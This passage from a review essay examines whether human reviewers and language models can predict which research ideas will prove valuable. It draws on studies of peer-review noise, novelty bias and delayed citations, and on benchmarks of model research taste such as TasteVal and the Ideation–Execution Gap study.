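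The NIH results also conflict with the view that reviewers can only weed out bad work. Scores separated grants best near the top of the scale, and there was no sign that reviewers screened out projects that led to rarely cited papers. Grant committees have information that NeurIPS reviewers may lack or are supposed to ignore, such as the applicant's record, but the adjustments should have removed much of that advantage. The NIH and NeurIPS results might also differ because of the field or the outcome measured, since a grant can lead to many papers and so gives reviewers more than one chance to be right.

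### Whether reviewers mark down new ideas

A consistent preference for familiar ideas would matter more to an explorer than random errors would. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for such a preference in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 accomplished researchers evaluated 15 proposals randomly assigned from a pool of 150, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

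A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary. The researchers measured novelty as the share of term pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if 6 are new, its novelty score is about 9%.

Evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower scores. A linear estimate puts the gap between the least and most novel proposals at about 2.7 points, but the relationship was not linear. Scores rose with novelty when novelty was low, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth.

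Boudreau and colleagues did not measure how the proposals turned out, so the evaluators may have been right to rate very novel ones lower. The study adjusted for the applicants' records and features of the proposals. Its authors acknowledge that very novel projects might be worth less on average, but they favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas that don't fit what they know. In a leading Swiss funding programme, applicants whose research was more novel also received lower ratings and were less likely to win a grant.

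Journals appear to favor novel work. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues studied submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. Editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the average acceptance rate was 32%. Reviewers were no more likely to disagree about novel manuscripts than about others.

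Manuscripts did best if they combined unusual elements with many conventional ones. The data leave out many rejected manuscripts that the researchers could not trace, including about half of those that the journal *Cell* rejected. If very novel manuscripts were especially likely to be rejected by every journal, their absence would make novelty look safer than it is.

Both findings could be right, because a manuscript includes results that a proposal lacks. A surprising idea contradicts what reviewers believe, so they have good reason to doubt it until they see evidence. An explorer choosing its next task has no results either, so the grant experiment is the closer comparison. A model that had learned how people react to finished work might not have learned how they react to untested ideas. If it had learned that too, it might have learned to rate the strangest ideas lower.

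### Recognition that comes late

Novel papers that do get published have more extreme outcomes than others. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined more than 660,000 papers from 2001. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields:

novelty = Σ (1 − similarity of the two journals)

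with the sum taken over the new pairs. About 89% of papers had none. The table compares these with the most novel 1% in each field, 15 years after publication.

| Outcome | Odds for the most novel papers |
|---|---|
| Among the 1% most cited overall | 57% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by other fields | 95% higher |
| Among the 1% most cited by their own field | No significant difference |
| Among the 10% least cited rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher |

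During the first few years, the most novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than similar papers. The measure may make novel papers look slightly more successful than they were, because Wang and colleagues counted a new combination only if a later paper reused it within three years, which excludes some combinations that led nowhere.

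One of their examples is a 2004 paper that described putting an automatic slicing machine inside an electron microscope. The microscope photographs the surface of a piece of tissue, the machine shaves off a thin slice, and the process repeats, so researchers can trace nerve cells through the whole block. Of the 171 pairs of journals the paper cites, 9 were new. The paper became important for mapping the brain, but it did not enter the top 1% for citations in biology until 2012.

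Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which receive little attention for years and then a burst of citations. They compare each paper's yearly citations, cₜ, with a straight line, ℓₜ, from its first year to its peak year, and add up the shortfall:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

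For example, a paper that gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in year ten has a B of 90. If its annual citations had risen by two each year, B would be 0. A 1906 paper on adsorption, the way substances stick to surfaces, has the highest score, 11,600, and its citations rose sharply only in 2002.

Ke and colleagues found that delays in recognition vary continuously, with no clear line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. About 80% of the most extreme cases received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The researchers who later found a use for these papers were often outside the group best placed to judge them at publication.

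An explorer can't efficiently find overlooked value just by pursuing whatever people ignore. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. Even if every sleeping beauty deserved its later fame, a system that revived neglected papers at random would need to try about a thousand to find one.

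### Citations also measure attention

All these studies rely heavily on citations, which partly reflect who got noticed. In one standard model, a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to one plus the number it already has. If two equally good papers start with no citations, each is equally likely to get the first, but whichever gets it then has a two-in-three chance of getting the second. An early lead can last for years even though the papers are equally good.

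Acceptance by a famous journal brings a paper readers, and that attention can make reviewers look more skilful than they are. Reviewers can also look less skilful than they are if a good paper goes unnoticed. In the NIH data, a score one standard deviation worse also went with 14% fewer patents that drew on the research. This is useful supporting evidence because private firms held most of those patents and had their own reasons for using the work.

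A late burst of citations doesn't always mean a late discovery. Citations of a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson took off in 2002, according to Ke and colleagues. The paper is an early source for principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer numbers. Statisticians had already used the technique for decades, so the burst probably came partly because citing Pearson for it became more common.

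### What averaging over many writers could fix

A model trained on the writing of millions of people might avoid some of these errors, because people's quirks tend to cancel out. Suppose each judge's error has a part that all the judges share, with variance S, and a private part, with variance P. The average of n judges then has an error variance of

S + P / n

At NeurIPS, P was about 1.27. Averaging three reviewers' judgments reduces it to 0.42, and averaging a hundred to about 0.01. A model that had learned the typical opinion could therefore be more consistent than any one reviewer, and might predict outcomes slightly better for that reason alone.

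Real committees gain less from averaging scores than the formula predicts. With variances of 1.28 and 1.27, the scores of two single reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.50, and the averages of two groups of three should reach about 0.75. The two NeurIPS committees' average scores had a correlation of only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as a match for their model, but they compare it with the figure for single reviewers. The shortfall suggests that reviewers on the same committee shared some errors, perhaps because they discussed the papers.

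Averaging judgments does not reduce S. If most experts mark down very novel proposals, the penalty remains in their average score, as Boudreau and colleagues point out about their own results. A model trained on such judgments would learn the penalty without the noise. It would probably also learn the effects of attention, since people write most about work that is already well known. A separate problem is that much of their praise comes after the work has succeeded.

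A model might avoid errors that are shared only within one field. The most novel papers and the sleeping beauties both got much of their recognition from people outside their fields. A model trained on the literature of every field could judge a chemistry proposal as a biologist or an engineer would, which a panel of chemists can't easily do. But it would have to identify the proposal's use in biology before any biologist had written about it, and prompting it for the typical expert's opinion would lose this advantage.

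Removing the noise also has a drawback. Cortes and Lawrence argue that it may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes, so that no type of paper is always rejected. Of the 680 rejected NeurIPS papers they traced, 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences, where other reviewers accepted them. If every laboratory and open-ended system relied on the same model, they would all miss any idea that it undervalued.

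## Tests of whether model judgments predict later results

Researchers can check a model's judgment of an idea by trying the idea out. They have done this mostly in machine learning, where an experiment may take only hours and usually gives a numerical result. Several of these tests include the strongest models of late 2026.

### A system that scores its own ideas

The AI Scientist (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is a system that runs small machine learning projects and writes them up as papers for less than $15 each. Its loop is much like OMNI-EPIC's. A language model is given an archive of earlier ideas, proposes an interesting new one, and rates it for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work. It then runs the experiments, drafts a paper, and has GPT-4o review it. The archive can include these review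 scores, so they can influence the next round of ideas.

Testing the interestingness scores would require comparing them with how the projects turned out. Lu and colleagues validated a different judgment, the automated reviewer's assessment of finished papers that included results. They gave the reviewer 500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2022 and compared its decisions with the conference's. Its accuracy, averaged over accepted and rejected papers, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. However, the conference announced its decisions two years before GPT-4o came out, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

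Models also tend to judge research too favorably. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed papers without an adjusted threshold, it accepted about 95% of those the conference had rejected. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes two benchmarks on which models consistently overrated research ideas.

Inflated scores do no harm if they rank the ideas correctly, but the ranking may be wrong too. *HindSight* (2026) compares a model's ratings of 200 machine-generated ideas with later papers. Ideas that the model rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper (rank correlation −0.29). This is partly expected, since few people will have pursued a really novel idea. As in the study by Zhong and colleagues, a missing match does not show that an idea is bad.

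### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out research ideas from their earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). In that earlier study, experts rated ideas by a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent as more novel than ideas by human researchers, 5.64 against 4.84 out of 10. All the ideas were about better ways to prompt language models.

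In the new study, 43 researchers each received a randomly chosen idea on a topic they had said they could work on. The agent had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19, and the researchers did not know which were which. They spent an average of 103 hours building the method, running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects, using much the same form as the reviewers of the original proposals.

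| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Excitement is the score closest to interest. It held steady for the human ideas and fell by 1.76 points for the model's.

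The model ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, but the final difference between them is not significant when each idea counts once. Si and colleagues attribute this to comparing each idea with itself, which removes the variation between ideas. That would help if good proposals tended to become good projects, but their figures show almost no such link. When two scores are unrelated, subtracting one from the other increases the noise, by about 40% if they vary equally.

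On excitement, the human ideas started 1.25 points behind the model's and finished 0.59 points ahead, so the two groups' changes differ by 1.84 points. With 43 ideas, that difference is large enough to distinguish from noise, but the final 0.59-point gap is not. The study therefore shows that the model's ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

The human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point. But reviews of the same project are not independent, because if an experiment fails, all of its reviewers see the same failure.

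The experts' first impressions also poorly predicted how individual ideas would turn out. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for model ideas. For excitement about model ideas it was −0.32, which would mean that more exciting proposals tended to become less exciting projects. With only 24 ideas, though, the true correlation could easily be zero.

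Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results, and several said they were assuming that the method would work. Some were also excited by plans that were too expensive to carry out. One model idea, called Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, included ratings by native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used automatic ratings to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ones. Researchers dropped a human evaluation from six model ideas, including this one, and from no human ideas. Another model idea required a dataset that does not exist. These changes explain only a little of the fall in scores, because the result was the same when the six ideas were excluded.

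A model that has learned from text what makes a proposal appealing can evidently write appealing proposals, and experts may not see the problems in a proposal until someone has worked on it for 100 hours. For a system in which one language model proposes ideas and another picks the most interesting to work well, the second model would have to be harder to mislead than the experts were.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may write sounder proposals. *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites several expert studies, some from 2026, for the finding that more novel ideas may be less feasible when people carry them out.

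### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers can't spend 100 hours testing every idea, so even a rough forecast of the result would be useful. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same published paper. A model read descriptions of both methods and predicted which had done better on more of the paper's tests. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs was newer than the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1.

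GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right, even with help from a program that searched earlier papers. After further training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, it got 77.0%. Wen and colleagues describe the models without this training as no better than guessing. That may be too harsh, because an answer counted only if the model gave it with the pair shown in both orders. Guessing would therefore have scored 25%, as in the test by Trehan and Chopra.

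In published papers the new method usually wins, so a model could do well just by recognising which method is new. Wen and colleagues checked for this by separating the pairs in which the newer method won from those in which it lost. The trained system was about equally accurate on both groups.

The comparison with people is less certain. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), a gap that could be due to chance. Another test used unpublished ideas from the project by Si and colleagues, so no model could have read about the results. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, and coin flips would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

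The rise from 51.9% to 77.0% suggests that GPT-4.1 already had relevant knowledge that a prompt did not bring out. Training on the same 6,000 examples improved the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the examples were not enough by themselves to produce the larger gain.

Newer models do fairly well without such training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose changes to working programs for eight past data science competitions. They tested the changes and compared the results for 269 of them with five models' predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes in score. Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, was right for 69%, with an R² of 0.13.

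Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea it ranks first brings on average √R², or 70%, of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea.

The mix of ideas probably raised the correlation, though. To get a range of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues had the models write half of the proposals with the aim of making the score worse. An explorer's shortlist would contain fewer such ideas, so the correlation would probably be lower, as it might have been in the mathematics study without 28 + 13. The models had probably also read about these competitions, which are public. Accuracy varied greatly between competitions, with GPT-6 Astra having an R² of 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

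General knowledge seems to matter less than experience of the particular setting. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,653 experiments in training and running language models. Claude Opus 5 predicted the benefit of changes whose results it had not seen. Its ranking of the changes had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual ranking, which rose to 0.77 when the prompt also contained records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

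In one setting, the researchers tested whether experience or longer reasoning helped more. The correlation was 0.61 with the least reasoning and 0.65 with the most, but adding the records raised it to 0.89 even with the least reasoning. Two simple statistical methods that used the same records averaged about 0.56 and 0.60 across the five settings, slightly better than Opus 5 without the records. These results fit Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory, in which human writing can supply starting assumptions that the learner then corrects.

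### Choosing experiments for a fixed goal

An explorer has to choose a series of experiments, each in light of the last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models do this on eight machine learning problems, such as selecting training data or modelling people's preferences. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours of computing time on a single processor.

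They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

for the same score. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

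Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the computing time of the best expert. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight problems and their results vary widely. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

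Opus 5.5 is therefore better than strong human researchers at choosing experiments of this kind. But the problems came with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which the model could not see its scores or find out how they were calculated. On these versions, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5. Neither fall is statistically significant with so few problems. The experts did not attempt these versions, and they might have slowed down just as much.

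The models also succeeded without inventing much. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some changed the structure of a known method, but none included a component new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions included no new components either, so the problems may not have required any.

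In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of agents working on programming and research tasks for choices whose value became clear only much later. They found points where two attempts at the same task went different ways, or where an agent took a wrong turn and later went back. They turned these into 502 questions. In each, a model reads the record up to that point and picks one of two directions, and the rest of the record shows which worked out better.

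The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the better direction in both orders 59.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, the models were right 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already in the record, but only 21.0% of the time, close to guessing, when it appeared after substantial further work. Telling two of the models to reason for longer made almost no difference.

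This weakness makes it harder to use models to find stepping stones, whose value tends to become clear late. But the test may exaggerate the weakness. Pan and colleagues removed questions that all their judge models could answer from the wording alone, which excluded the easiest choices. Luck also has more time to affect results that come late, so even a perfect judge would sometimes pick the direction that happened to lose.

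In all these tests, someone other than the model chose the goal. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste but acknowledge that TasteVal does not measure it. A kitchen robot could find the fastest way to rearrange silverware in half the time an expert would need without detecting that the job was pointless.

### Learning taste from citations

Researchers can test judgments about which problems matter against citations, the largest record of what turned out to matter. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) paired papers from the same field and period, where one paper had received many more citations than the other. A model reads each paper's title, abstract and date and predicts which paper was cited more.

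They used reinforcement learning to train several models on such pairs, drawn from a set of more than 700,000. In this method, a model tries each question several times, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The table shows the percentage of pairs that two of the models got right in both orders.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-30B, before | Qwen3-30B, after |
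|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Conference review scores | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

The models were trained only on papers published up to 2024 and tested on newer ones. Their accuracy also rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers by the same senior researcher in the same subfield and quarter of the year, and on pairs about closely related topics. Recognising a famous laboratory or a fashionable subject can therefore explain only part of the improvement. Training Qwen3-4B only on computer science papers also raised its accuracy on physics papers from 51.8% to 60.6%.

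Some of the gain may come from more consistent judgments rather than better taste. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. It probably began by usually picking whichever paper came first, or whichever came second, and training corrected this, since it is unlikely to have preferred the less-cited paper almost every time. Qwen3-4B had less of this habit to unlearn, but the published percentages do not separate gains in consistency from gains in taste.

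The gain shows that a simple prompt did not get the best possible judgments out of Qwen3-4B, but it leaves open whether pretraining can supply them. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the papers up to 2024 without this training, more than the trained Qwen3-4B and almost as much as the trained Qwen3-30B. Like the Qwen models, GPT-5.4 had been post-trained, so its score can't be credited to pretraining alone.

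GPT-5.4 may also have learned from its training data which papers succeeded. A model released in 2026 was probably trained on many later papers that cite the successful ones, and perhaps on blog posts and lectures about them. The test on papers from 2025 did not include GPT-5.4, and its training data might have included those papers anyway. Memory seems less important for the Qwen models. Without the citation training, Qwen3-4B did slightly better on the papers from 2025 than on the older ones, although the newer pairs may be easier. Tong and colleagues report that the gains from training remained when they tested each model only on papers published after its release.

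The trained models learned something about which papers will be popular, but citations partly measure attention. The two models' gains in predicting online attention were a little under two thirds as large as their gains in predicting citations, so popularity is probably part of what they learned. The models also judged finished papers, whereas an explorer has to choose before there are any results.

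Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach other models to propose ideas. The judge compared a model's proposals with one another, and training made the winners more likely. Afterwards, a panel of three language models preferred the larger model's new proposals to its old ones 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the judge was Qwen3-4B without its citation training. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to write proposals that a language model prefers, and did not require citation training.

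Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out these proposals. The ideas in Si and colleagues' study had also impressed readers before anyone tried them.

### Removing hindsight

A model can't remember the answer if it is tested on events that happened after its training. *InquiTree* (2026), a test of research agents, reports that they do worse on papers published after their training data ended, so memory can make a real difference to scores. But these tests leave little time to see whether an idea turns out to be valuable. Zhong and colleagues, for example, had only eight months of later papers.

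Another approach is to look for foresight that can't come from memory. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tries this in astronomy. A simple program searches abstracts published before a chosen date for contradictions, such as one team detecting a substance on an object and another failing to find it, and turns each one into a research question. The program contains no language model, so it can't have memorised later findings, yet its questions anticipated later research to some extent. GPT-4.1, working alone from the same period's abstracts, is hard to compare with the program because only 5% of its questions named a particular object.

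The most thorough way to keep later knowledge out of a language model's judgments is to train it only on older text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, the model describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. The training text of *GPT-1905*, a smaller model, covers Max Planck's early work but not special relativity. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1905 is a poor substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, its later knowledge still affects its answers.

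Such a model would let researchers test its judgments against a century of later results that are absent from its training data. They could describe fifty lines of work that physicists were pursuing in 1904 and prompt GPT-1905 to select those that deserved more effort. They could compare its selections with what physicists of the time called important (stated interest), what those physicists worked on (revealed interest), and what later physics built on (fruitfulness).

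But later knowledge is difficult to keep out of training data. The standard version of GPT-1900, a related model, was trained partly on text from after 1900. Its developers trained a cleaner version, which they describe in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by testing several such models on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff, its training data included later text. Even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account in the training data.

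These models are also small and were trained on far less text than current ones. GPT-1905 has about 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, or pieces of words. If it chose badly among the fifty topics, that might be because it was weak at physics rather than because the writing of its time contained no clues. A good result would be more informative, but only if the list of topics was fair. A modern researcher compiling the list would know which topics had mattered and might describe those more attractively. Drawing the topics at random from the journals of 1904 would avoid this, but many would be so obscure that nobody now knows what came of them.
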